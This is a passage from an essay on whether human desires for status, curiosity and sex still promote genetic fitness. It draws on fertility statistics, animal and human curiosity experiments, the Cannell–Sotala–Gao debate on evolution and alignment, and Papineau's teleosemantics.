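| Britain, born 1958 | income | 0.10 |

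The effect is weakest in the industrial countries, although part of the difference may come from using a single year's income, which varies more than accumulated wealth does. Even these weak effects are not negligible for selection, since they fall near the middle of the range biologists have measured in wild animals.

Martin Kolk later used Swedish registers to add up the incomes of people born between 1940 and 1970 over most of their working lives. Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in all of these birth cohorts. Women with higher lifetime incomes had fewer children in the earliest cohorts, but this gradually reversed, so the British figure for women born in 1958 may reflect when they lived rather than a lasting difference between the sexes.

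Nettle and Pollet conclude from their results that "Men pursue status and resources in order to convert these into reproductive success". Tooby and Cosmides objected to just this way of speaking, and the British data, like those from Ifaluk, do not show what the men were trying to do.

### Fewer children with better prospects

Successful people might also have small families to have more descendants in the long run. If two well-educated children with a good inheritance are more likely to marry and raise families than five poor ones, parents who stop at two could have more great-grandchildren. On this view, educated people's low fertility would not conflict with their evolutionary fitness.

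In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested the idea on about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and on their descendants. The descendants of people who had few children did better socially and economically over four generations, and the benefit was greatest in families that already had a high position. But these descendants did not have more children to make up for coming from small families, so people who had more children ended up with more descendants.

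The result fits parents who care about their children's place in society and are willing to have fewer children to improve it. Before reliable contraception, such parents had much less control over family size, and their concern would more often have helped the children they had anyway. In Sweden it appears to have reduced the number of descendants. If so, the wish for status has begun to work against the function it was selected for. But the study can't show what the parents were thinking, and some may have had small families for other reasons.

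### What respect is still good for

Status is therefore still partly linked to reproduction. Across a population of men, higher income still goes with slightly more children, while more education goes with fewer in Britain and the United States. For a particular person, there can be no link at all. A promotion won't change how many children the forty-year-old woman has, but she still minds if a colleague takes the credit for her work.

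She may mind because she wants respect for its own sake, as she wants sex, or because respect is useful. In the societies von Rueden and Jaeggi studied, high-status men had more allies, who helped them in conflicts, illness and food shortages. In an office, a good reputation protects people from redundancy and gets their suggestions heard. A person with no inherited liking for respect could still see the value of these things and learn to pursue status within a few years of starting work.

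Both explanations are probably true of most people, and removing the link between status and children can't distinguish between them, because status still has other uses. A more informative case would be someone who has almost no further use for respect, such as a dying scientist who spends her last weeks correcting an account of who made a discovery. She still has another goal if she is doing it for her students' careers, or simply because the account is false. If she only wants people to know that she made the discovery, she wants their respect for itself. Even then, only her history could show whether she had always wanted it for itself, as with the man who keeps walking after his train is cancelled.

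## Curiosity that serves no further purpose

The origin of curiosity is easier to study than the origin of the dying scientist's desire for respect. Nobody can say whether she always wanted respect for its own sake, because nobody observed how she came to want it. But babies and young animals explore almost as soon as they can, so researchers can ask whether they have had time to learn that exploring is useful.

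In the 1930s and 1940s, many psychologists thought that animals explored only because exploring had led to food or safety. The most influential theory was Clark Hull's. As Singh and colleagues explain in their 2010 article, Hull held that animals have a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, and learn to want everything else. If a light comes on before every meal, for example, a hungry animal comes to like the light and will work to turn it on. Psychologists call the light a secondary reinforcer. On this theory, animals come to like exploring in the same way.

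### Puzzles, windows and electrified grids

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without any reward. He concluded that monkeys have a separate drive to manipulate things. Singh and colleagues list other findings that were hard to explain with Hull's theory. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

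These experiments show that the urge to explore can be strong, but they don't show where it comes from. Hull's supporters could say that an adult monkey had learned to like handling things because handling them, as when it peeled fruit, had so often produced food.

In *Curiosidad y exploracion* (1970), a Spanish translation of his 1966 article in *Science*, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne replied that exploration appears too soon after birth to be learned in Hull's way. A baby would have to explore many times and find that hunger or pain usually went away soon afterwards, and a newborn has had almost no time for this. Yet in one study Berlyne describes, newborns already looked longer at a chequerboard of four squares than at boards of 16 or 144. This may partly reflect which patterns they could see clearly, but it is hard to imagine how being fed could have taught them the preference.

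Singh and colleagues add a second step to Berlyne's argument. A secondary reinforcer loses its power unless the pairing is repeated now and then. If the light keeps coming on and no meal follows, the animal eventually stops working for it. But animals keep working for a chance to explore even when exploring never brings them food.

Interest in any particular object does fade. Rats explore a new enclosure less and less over time, and when they return after a break, they explore it again but with less energy each time. They seem to lose interest because the enclosure is familiar, not because they found no food there. Berlyne reports that a rat is more likely to sniff an object it has never seen than one it came across a few minutes earlier.

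Curiosity's early appearance matters more here than its persistence. A goal adopted as a means can also persist after it stops being useful, so persistence alone wouldn't distinguish curiosity from the old saver's thrift. But the saver began saving for a comfortable retirement, whereas a newborn doesn't start looking at patterns in order to get something else. This is the best evidence from any of the four drives that a want can be a final end from the start. It doesn't show that all adult curiosity began this way, since a detective presumably had to learn to find tyre tracks interesting.

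### Information that changes nothing

An animal that explores a maze might find something useful there. To rule this out, researchers offer information that can't affect what the animal gets.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two thirsty macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. A few seconds later the monkey received either a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. Choosing one colour brought up a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while choosing the other brought up a random symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always.

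The monkeys might have used the information to prepare for the water, for instance by tensing their cheeks to enjoy it more. So in a second version of the experiment, an informative symbol always appeared well before the water, and the monkeys could choose only whether to see one even earlier. They still wanted to know as soon as possible. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

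The researchers also recorded 47 brain cells they took to be dopamine neurons, which fire when an animal has reason to expect more reward than before. The cells that responded to news of a large drink also responded when the monkey learned that information was coming. The response was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) later found in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* that people and monkeys weigh information against other rewards in much the same way.

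People behave much like the macaques. Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, had people draw prizes from two lotteries and let them ask about one. Players received both prizes from one randomly chosen round, so asking could not change the payment. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026), people could inflate a balloon to earn more money, but lost the money if it burst. They could then find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Recent research suggests that people strongly want to know this, even though it can lead to regret. Some players may have hoped to learn about the next balloon, so this information was less clearly useless than the macaques'.

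### Risking a shock to learn a trick

People will also take risks to satisfy their curiosity. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 people videos of magic tricks and asked how much they wanted to know the secret of each. A wheel of fortune then displayed the odds of a gamble, with a 17 to 83 per cent chance of losing. Participants who gambled and won might learn the secret after the experiment, and those who lost could expect an electric shock. All of them had felt a sample shock beforehand and wore the electrodes throughout. In other rounds, the participants, who had not eaten for a while, could gamble for food.

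People gambled less often when a shock was more likely, and more often when they were more curious. A one-unit increase in the curiosity rating multiplied the odds of accepting a gamble by about 3.2, compared with 3.1 for how much they wanted the food. If someone had an even chance of accepting, either increase would raise it to about 76 per cent.

To test whether curiosity made people too optimistic about winning, Lau and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 29 people estimated their chances. They found no sign that curious people thought their chances were better. A third group of 61 people made similar choices in a brain scanner, half of them for the answers to trivia questions instead of tricks. This time the desire for food had a stronger effect than curiosity, perhaps because the long preparation for the scan made people hungrier. The striatum, a region involved in reward, was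 more active when people accepted a gamble, whatever the prize. Lau and colleagues warn that the striatum does other things too, so this does not prove that curiosity and hunger work in the same way.

People can be curious enough about an electric shock to give themselves one. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), participants asked to entertain themselves with their thoughts could also give themselves shocks. When offered four types, a large majority tried them all, and many said afterwards that they had been curious. Fewer people shocked themselves in a study where they had already felt each strength, as expected if they wanted to find out what the shocks were like. But participants did not prefer shocks of unpredictable strength, which the researchers would have taken as a sign of curiosity. The few people who gave themselves hundreds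 of shocks may have been testing how much they could stand.

### A policy that pays on average

Information is normally valuable because it helps an animal act better, as *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025) explains. But an animal can't know how useful a discovery will be before making it. A general habit of finding things out may help on average even if most discoveries are useless. The useless cases would then be by-products, and the macaques would be showing a habit that works well in the wild but can't help them in the laboratory.

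Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, provide some support for this from simulations. They gave artificial agents different kinds of internal reward and let them explore many environments. Which reward worked best depended on the environment, but agents that sought a mixture of novelty and information gain were always close to the best at exploring. The same mixture also served them very well in collecting external rewards. (The agents that Singh and colleagues gave a lifelong reward for opening boxes are a simpler example.)

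Starlings may show curiosity that serves no further purpose. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, review experiments in which starlings and pigeons chose an informative option even when it gave them only a fifth as much food. One explanation is that in the wild, a bird that learns no food is coming can leave and look elsewhere, but in the laboratory it has to wait. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, found that people were drawn to unfamiliar options even when unfamiliarity had nothing to do with the outcome. They think the brain treats novelty as a rough sign that an option is uncertain and so may be worth trying.

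This is probably the right account of why people are curious, but it is an ultimate explanation, so it is compatible with people wanting knowledge for its own sake. Three other explanations compete with the idea that curiosity is a desire for knowledge itself, because they concern what the curious person or animal wants now.

First, people may seek information because they expect that it might be useful. To test this, we would have to convince them that it never will be and see whether they still want it. A magic trick is not ideal, because someone who learns the secret can use it to amuse friends. Advance news of a lottery prize is better, because the recipient will soon learn the prize anyway. A result from 2026 also counts against this explanation. If curiosity were an estimate of whether an answer was worth the effort, people should be less curious when the answer takes more work to get.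 In three experiments, *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found almost no such effect. The exception was among people who felt sure they already knew the answer. They were more curious when they needed 15 key presses to see it than when they needed 60.

Second, an animal may want good news rather than information. Suppose the symbol for a large drink is worth 3 to a macaque, because it has often come before a large drink, and the symbol for a small one is worth −1. If the two are equally likely, the informative target is worth 1 on average, while a meaningless symbol is worth nothing. The macaque would choose the informative target without caring about knowledge. Its preference would then be a case of Hull's secondary reinforcement. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka accept that their experiment can't rule out this explanation.

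An animal that wanted only good news would have no interest in a signal that could bring only bad news. Pigeons behave this way, according to Ajuwon and colleagues, but rats prefer the informative option even when no distinct signal announces the food. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018) notes that people also want to know about unpleasant events, including ones they can't change. A desire for good news may explain the pigeons' behavior, but it can't fully explain people's. Ajuwon and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of humanlike curiosity in another species comes from rhesus macaques. They would like to see whether animals also seek information unrelated to food, such as information about one another.

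Third, people may want to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling. Berlyne defined curiosity as discomfort caused by a lack of information. He found some preliminary support in an experiment where people shown a blurred picture worked harder to see a sharp version of it than to see a different sharp picture. If he was right, an answer might be only a means to relief. But someone who wanted only relief would be just as happy to forget the question as to have it answered, and many people would surely refuse to forget it. None of the experiments described here gave people that choice. Lau and colleagues also say there is little direct evidence that curiosity is unpleasant.

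### Questions that no ancestor asked

People can be curious about almost anything, whereas hunger is always for food and sexual desire is nearly always for other people. Berlyne's account of what makes things interesting helps to explain why. He listed properties such as novelty, surprise and complexity, and called them "collative" because they depend on comparing one thing with another, often something the person has met before. Novelty depends on what a person has already met, so people become interested in different things as they learn. Babies of eight weeks prefer a moderately complex chequerboard, but by twenty weeks they prefer one with 24 squares on each side.

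Novelty alone is not enough, however. The static on an untuned television is always new, but there is nothing to learn from it. Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer, in *Motivated Cognition*, propose that curiosity evolved to help animals discover useful regularities, and that it steers them towards things they can make progress in learning.

Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, found a similar tendency in a game that offered no reward. Japanese macaques pressed one of two buttons to make a puppet pop up from behind a hedge. One button made it appear in nearly the same place each time, while the other made it appear less predictably, around a spot that moved every few turns. The monkeys chose the less predictable puppet 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent when the same buttons produced only a sound. In a second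 experiment the alternative was a puppet that appeared completely at random, and the share of choices going to the moderately unpredictable one rose from 46.4 to 59.9 per cent. Only eight monkeys contributed to the first result and five to the second, and they responded more slowly in later sessions of the first experiment, perhaps from boredom. Still, the study is a modern counterpart to Harlow's puzzles, and it suggests that the monkeys were not simply seeking as much surprise as possible.

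A mind that finds learnable things interesting can become absorbed in something that did not exist when the interest evolved. A child who has learned to divide may notice that 7 and 11 can't be shared out equally and wonder whether such numbers, called primes, ever run out. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that they don't. Wondering about primes very probably did not help anyone in the Pleistocene leave more descendants. Selection did not need to favour an interest in them, because people who liked finding things out and could learn to count could become interested in primes anyway.

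Hunger and sexual desire also have modern objects, but these resemble the old ones. Ice cream attracts people with sugar and fat, as some ancestral foods did, and sex with contraception is an ancient activity with one of its effects removed. Mathematics does not resemble an ancestral activity in this way. Someone who knew everything about the Pleistocene diet could guess fairly well which desserts people enjoy today, but would find it much harder to predict number theory from a list of what hunter-gatherers were curious about.

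Professional mathematicians want salaries and the respect of their peers as well as answers to their questions, and few people would sit through years of exercises from curiosity alone. These other motives explain much less about a woman who works on a number puzzle on the train home, tells nobody about it and throws the paper away once she has solved it.

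## Whether people have escaped genetic fitness

Some things people do, such as solving number puzzles or having sex while on the pill, add nothing to their genetic fitness. Such examples are easy to find, but they don't show that human drives in general no longer promote fitness. Most people still have children, and some writers think humans are doing extremely well by the standard of natural selection.

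### Births and population

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have in her life if she had them at the current rate for each age. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run without migration. The world's rate fell from around 5 in the 1960s to 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* reports that by 2024 the rate was below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, home to 68 per cent of the world's people.

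MUFG's *Startling Math of TFR* (2026) lists the UN estimates for 2026 for the twenty largest economies. Only Saudi Arabia is still above replacement.

| Country | Births per woman, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2.27 |
| Indonesia | 2.08 |
| India | 1.93 |
| Mexico | 1.85 |
| United States | 1.62 |
| United Kingdom | 1.53 |
| Germany | 1.46 |
| Japan | 1.23 |
| China | 1.03 |
| South Korea | 0.76 |

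At South Korea's rate, a hundred people, half of them women, would have 38 children and about 14 grandchildren. The 2026 figures are projections, because the current edition of the United Nations population estimates dates from 2024. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) gives more recent rates of around 0.8 children per woman for South Korea, after two years of increases, and 0.87 for Singapore in 2025, a record low. At the other extreme, Somalia and Chad have rates of 5.9, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?*

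The human population is still growing. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates it at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The large number of young people already alive accounts for 79 per cent of the growth expected by 2054, because they will have children even if each has few. Population can therefore keep rising for decades after fertility falls below replacement level.

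Other forecasters expect the peak sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think humanity has probably already fallen below replacement. Aris explains that they put the global replacement rate at about 2.20, because more children die young in poor countries, and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Part of their evidence is that 37 countries recorded 9.3 per cent fewer births than the UN had projected. IHME's *Fertility forecasts and their implications for population growth* (2024) predicts that by 2100 fertility will be too low to sustain the population in 97 per cent of countries and territories. All of the forecasts put most of the world below replacement by the end of the century, though they differ about dates.

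### Eight billion people as a success

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks people with these worries overlook how well humans have done. He wrote the essay for a debate about AI, but its claim about people can be judged separately. He scores a species by how many copies of its genes exist. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. On that measure, he thinks it doesn't matter that people have sex for pleasure and invented condoms. He also suspects that a species whose members thought only about fitness would have done badly, which fits the economists' models of why selection produces other desires.

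Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier species that became intelligent and then died out, but nobody has found any. This is weak evidence, because very few species have come close to building anything that would leave ruins. Humans have had the pill for less than seventy years, too short a time to show what reliable contraception does to a species.

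His score also depends on when one counts. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, calculate that unless fertility rises back towards replacement, the world's population will have exceeded two billion for only about 400 years. In that case, four-fifths of all human births, past and future, have already happened.

Most people still want children. In a UN survey of 14,000 people in 14 countries, described in Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, most thought two or three children ideal, and nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they would like. The survey supports Cannell's view that a wish for children still motivates people. It also shows that other wants, or circumstances such as the cost of a flat, often prevent people from fulfilling that wish.

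A broader defence is that natural selection favours whatever lasts, including tools and ideas as well as genes. A humanity that spread through the galaxy would then be a success for selection even if its members had few children or no DNA. But mountains also last, so they would count as successes too. The process that shaped hunger and sexual desire was much narrower and worked through differences in how many descendants organisms left.

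### Population size, family size and what people aim at

Cannell's critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to their rivals*, even when those genes make the species less numerous. One of Cannell's readers describes a gene that helps its carriers a little and harms everyone a little. For example, suppose that while the gene is rare, organisms without it leave 1.2 offspring each and carriers leave 1.3. Once every organism has the gene, the combined harm reduces this to 0.9. An organism that lost the gene would leave only 0.8, so selection keeps the gene even though the population is shrinking.

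Trees may be a mild example. Sotala's *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* takes it from a textbook. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and gets more water and nutrients. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade one another and put so much into growing wood that they all produce less fruit than the bushes did.

Cannell answers that species and local groups compete too, so a gene that ruins its group may disappear along with it. That can happen, but his critics are right that most selection takes place within populations. They also concede that when a population has plenty of room to grow, selection comes closer to favouring greater numbers. Humans have had plenty of room recently, so population size has some bearing on their past success, but it is the wrong measure of whether people now behave as fitness would require.

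To judge whether people have escaped genetic fitness, we have to compare how many children they raise with how many they could raise. For example, a couple in Seoul may have one child when they could raise four. Although more people are alive than ever before, this couple's share of the next generation is smaller than it could have been. They have knowingly traded fitness for something else, perhaps a better school for their daughter or more time for their work.

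Family size doesn't show what people are aiming for either. The salaried men of Ifaluk could have had large families without thinking about descendants, and a duke obsessed with his bloodline might have died childless. Cannell says the old nobility consciously pursued something like fitness, and he may be right about some of them, but an heir, a title and a family name are not the same as genes, even if they often went together.

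Thought experiments can separate what people value from genetic fitness. Suppose someone offered to replace a woman's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a device that guided her to safe places with plenty of food more reliably than the enjoyment did, without making her any less attractive. If she cared only about fitness, she would accept. Most people would refuse without first working out the effect on their grandchildren. Most parents would also go on loving a child whose DNA somehow turned into another material, and hardly anyone would agree to be killed and replaced by a being devoted to spreading their genes.

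These cases are far-fetched, but ordinary behavior supports the same conclusion. A man who aimed at fitness would be eager to donate to sperm banks, which offer him children for almost no effort or expense, yet most men never donate. This doesn't contradict Cannell's count of genes, because a species can be numerous even if many of its members have fewer children than they could and almost none of them aim at fitness.

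### Fitness as a measure of selection

Sotala objects to the premise that selection ever aimed people at fitness. He thinks selection favours particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. He imagines breeding moths and favouring pale ones because he likes them. He starts with 100 moths, in which 60 per cent of the copies of a colour gene are pale and the rest dark. He breeds all the moths with two pale copies, three-quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each breeding moth passes on a hundred copies, the pale version leaves 45 copies for every one it started with and the dark version leaves 32.5. In the next generation, 67.5 per cent of the copies are pale.

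The fitnesses 45 and 32.5 measure how much the breeder favoured pale moths. But it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness, because whatever trait he chose, his choice would have given the genes for it the highest fitness. According to Sotala, the calculation is the same when birds do the choosing, by eating the moths they can see.

In nature, the favoured trait may also change. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors, along with an antidote that protects them. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin's benefit outweighs the energy needed to make it. Once they have killed everything without the antidote, the toxin is useless, and bacteria that make only the antidote do better. When hardly any toxin is left, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither take over. Toxin-makers can then invade these unprotected bacteria and start the cycle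 again. Because selection favours the toxin at one time and its absence at another, Sotala sees no single trait as the target of selection throughout.

Leo Gao replies to Sotala that the traits natural selection favours aren't arbitrary. A breeder can choose a colour and then arrange for moths of that colour to survive, but in a wood full of birds, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and the colour follows from that. If the trees darken, dark moths become common because they survive better. It therefore seems reasonable to say that survival and reproduction are closer to what selection favours than any particular colour is.

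I think Gao is right about this. The winning trait changes over the bacterial cycle, but at every stage the winning type won because it left more copies than its rivals. But Sotala is right that this gives no reason to expect any organism to want fitness.

### Old drives with new results

Sotala also denies that contraception caused a break with the past. He argues that sexual desire alone was never enough to leave descendants, because a newborn dies if nobody looks after it. People also needed to want children and to care for them, and most still do.

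People have not always raised as many children as they could. Sotala quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood* on foragers who limited their families by killing or abandoning newborns. The Ache of Paraguay killed or abandoned about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Children burden foragers, who have to carry them from camp to camp, whereas farmers can put children to work and have larger families. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things they want. People who now choose a career or a smaller family are weighing them in the same way under different conditions. Even computer games satisfy old wants, such as company, stories and a feeling of competence.

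Gao accepts almost all of this, but he doesn't think it answers the argument, which is that the old drives now have different results because the world has changed. That doesn't require people to have acquired new drives. He guesses that even foragers had enough children to replace themselves.

The forager example supports Gao's argument more than Sotala's. A mother who has to walk all day with a toddler might lose both children if she tries to keep a second, so she may raise more children in the end by giving up the newborn. A couple in a rich country who stop at one child are usually in no such danger, and the Swedish families that stayed small had fewer descendants four generations later. The couple may weigh children against other goods as the forager did, but their choice lowers their fitness. This is a mismatch in Tooby and Cosmides's sense.

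In a later exchange, Sotala agreed that a drive keeps doing whatever it does even if the results no longer match those it was selected for, but he rejected the stronger claim that people now do things completely divorced from what selection favoured. Birth rates support him on both points. Two-thirds of people live in countries where the inherited mixture of wants no longer produces enough children to replace the parents. But women worldwide still have more than two children each on average, which would be very strange if people had stopped caring about children.

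### Whether selection will restore fertility

The separation between human drives and reproduction may not last. People who want large families have more children than people who want none. If how many children people want is partly genetic, later generations should gradually come to want more. Collins, in *Fertility is going to go up*, traces this idea to the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Burger and DeLong (2016), in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?*, criticise demographers for assuming that low fertility will last, since genes partly influence fertility, which also responds to social and ecological conditions.

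The argument depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* argues that contraception, higher incomes and changes in women's roles have temporarily raised the heritability of family size by changing which traits affect it. Indifference to babies, for example, has more effect now than it had before contraception. Without such changes, one might expect the heritability of family size to be close to zero, because selection should have removed any genes for small families long ago.

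Breeders have a simple formula for how fast a trait responds to selection:

*R* = *h*²*S*.

Here *h*² is the heritability, *S* is how far the parents of the next generation differ from the average of their own generation, and *R* is the resulting change. Suppose half of all couples have one child and half have three, so the average is two. Three-quarters of the children then come from the larger families, and the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children, so *S* is 0.5. With a heritability of 0.3, *R* is 0.15, so the next generation would average 2.15 children per couple if nothing else changed.

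In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page applied the formula to UN projections. Their main result, as reported in *How Long Will Population Fall?* on the blog Overcoming Bias, is that world fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, instead of 1.82 without heritability. This assumes a heritability of 0.3 and thirty-year generations. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* calls the idea highly plausible, but warns that the model relies on many strong assumptions.

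The most doubtful assumption is that fertility will otherwise settle near replacement. In the example with one-child and three-child families, selection adds 0.15 children per couple in a generation. The world's fertility rate fell by 1.1 children per woman between 1990 and 2024, slightly more than a generation. Genes spread far too slowly to have caused this fall, and selection as strong as in the example would not have stopped it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that 219 of 236 countries have their own downward trend, and that none of these trends is levelling off.

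Culture can change faster than genes partly because people copy others who are not their parents. A woman who decides against children leaves no descendants to inherit her view, but her friends may adopt it. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* argues that biologists can't understand low fertility without studying this kind of transmission.

*Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* makes two objections. The first is that fertility is also falling in the groups that have the most children, and in some of them it is already below replacement. The second is that children of large families don't always have large families. Suppose that couples in a large-family group have three children each, but only 60 per cent of those children go on to want large families. Each couple then has an average of 1.8 children who carry on the pattern, fewer than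 the two needed to replace the parents. The group will shrink despite its high birth rate unless enough people from small families join it.

A co-author of the 2019 model accepted part of the criticism in a comment on Overcoming Bias. The comment said that heritability works against the decline in fertility, but that it is fair to ask whether fertility will rise above replacement.

Some evidence suggests that the make-up of a population affects its birth rate. In *Intergenerational Dynamics and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl (2016) used data from 40 developing countries to study how closely daughters' family sizes resemble their mothers'. The results were consistent with a theory in which this resemblance first speeds up a country's fertility decline and later slows it. But daughters get both genes and upbringing from their mothers, so the resemblance doesn't show that selection is changing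 inherited desires.

Selection may not favour the same traits for long. The recent fall in births has been greatest among poorer and less educated women, who used to have the most children. Sawyer (2026), in *New Paper*, quotes a prediction by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick that richer and better-educated people will come to have more children than others in the same country. If so, any genes that selection favoured because they were associated with little schooling could soon be at a disadvantage, like the toxin in Sotala's bacteria.

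Some biologists fear that evolution will make the decline in fertility worse. Aitken (2024), in *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*, calls this the post-transition trap. He is concerned about fecundity, the physical ability to have children, rather than the wish for them. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, agree. They think fertility fell too quickly for selection to have pushed fecundity in any direction, but that weaker selection against harmful mutations can reduce fecundity within a few generations. That would be surprisingly fast, since new mutations usually build up slowly. Selection could also increase the desire for children while fecundity declined, and more people would then want babies they could not conceive without help.

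Selection is still acting on human drives, because people differ in how many children they have and some of those differences are probably inherited. If Collins and Page are right, people in 2100 may want children more than people do today. But selection only changes how common different kinds of people are in later generations, so it can't change what a woman of forty wants during her life.

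## Whether a drive represents the end it was selected for

The woman of forty would say she doesn't want descendants. But some philosophers think that what a desire is *for* depends on why selection favoured it, and selection favoured sexual desire because it led to offspring. This suggests that she wants descendants without knowing it. If so, every time she had sex on the pill she would fail to get something she wanted, and contraception would have taken away an end she held.

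The older and simpler view is that each appetite has its own object. The English clergyman Joseph Butler defended it in sermons published in 1726, against people who thought everyone always acts for their own advantage. According to EBSCO's *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel by Joseph Butler*, he held that the object of hunger is eating food, not relief from discomfort or a pleasant sensation. Similarly, an angry man who attacks his persecutor is not usually thinking that a fight will make him happy.

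Butler also noticed that an appetite can serve an end the person doesn't have in mind. In the first sermon he said that hunger would keep people alive even if they saw no reason to live, and that people who care only about their reputation often do good to others. He credited God with both results, whereas a biologist would now credit natural selection with the first and perhaps the second.

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer had a darker view of sexual love, in which instinct deceives individuals by making what is good for the species look good to them. *Texte de Schopenhauer*, a passage reprinted in French, compares a lover to an insect that braves any danger to find the right flower, dung or larva for its eggs. Schopenhauer thought that a man pursues a particular woman with the same care and serves only the species by doing so, even when he ruins his life with a foolish marriage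 or loses his fortune and honour in an affair.

Deception normally involves a false belief, but a woman of forty on the pill has no false belief about what sex will lead to. Schopenhauer could answer that some illusions survive correction, as when two equal lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. But a person can have an illusion about how good something would be without secretly wanting children. A man who ruins himself for love may get the woman he wanted and find that he also wanted his money and his reputation. To decide whether he wanted a child as well, we need an account of what makes a desire about one thing rather than another.

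### What makes a desire about something

A desire is presumably a state of the brain, and it isn't obvious how a state of the brain can be about ice cream. A desire can't be about whatever it causes. A desire for ice cream may lead someone to eat ice cream, but it may also make her put on weight or send her to a shop that is shut. If she wanted everything her desire caused, none of her desires could go unsatisfied.

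Teleosemantics offers a way to choose among these effects. It explains what a mental state is about by the state's function, which its supporters usually take to be what natural selection or a similar process selected the state for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). In *Is Representation Rife?*, the philosopher David Papineau applies this first to desires. On his account, a desire is for whatever effect it was selected to produce.

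Beliefs are explained after desires, because no belief has a result of its own. A belief guides actions towards whatever the person wants, so its content is the condition under which those actions would succeed. If someone goes to the fridge because she wants ice cream, she believes that there is ice cream in the fridge, even if she is remembering ice cream that was there last week.

A desire has a series of functions, which makes it difficult to say which one it represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a version of this problem with a frog that flicks its tongue at small, black, moving things. The brain state that triggers the flick might represent a fly. But catching a fly is useful only if the frog swallows it, swallowing it is useful only if it provides nutrients, and nutrients affect selection only if the frog eventually reproduces. So the state might equally represent a source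 of nutrients, or something that enhances reproduction. Papineau calls such a series a "concertina". Sexual desire has a concertina that runs from sexual activity through conception to healthy offspring, and the early effects gave no selective advantage without the later ones.

If the content of a desire were the last item in its concertina, hunger, lust and the fear of snakes would all be desires for the same thing. That would leave no way to explain why hunger leads a person to the fridge and the fear of snakes makes her run. A theory of content has to allow for these differences, so Papineau needs a reason to identify the content with an earlier item in the series.

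### Which part is at fault

His reason comes from the philosopher Karen Neander, who asked which organ would be at fault if each effect failed to occur. One function of the lungs is to get oxygen to the muscles. If the muscles get none, the heart may have failed while the lungs work perfectly. But if the blood in the lungs takes up no oxygen, the lungs are at fault. Getting oxygen into the blood is therefore the function specific to the lungs, which share the later effects with other organs.

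Papineau proposes that a desire is for the result peculiar to it in this sense. If a couple have sex and don't conceive, the cause may be a lack of normal eggs or sperm rather than a fault in their desire. He says that only a lack of sexual activity implies that the desire is malfunctioning. This is too strong, since a sailor alone at sea has no sex even though nothing is wrong with his desire. But Neander's question still separates the desire's contribution from that of the reproductive organs, provided it is asked about favourable circumstances.

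After a vasectomy, a man's desire still leads to sex, but the cut tubes prevent conception. Hormone treatment for prostate cancer often stops reproduction at an earlier point, because the man no longer wants sex. On Papineau's account, only the desire of the man on hormone treatment has failed to perform its own function.

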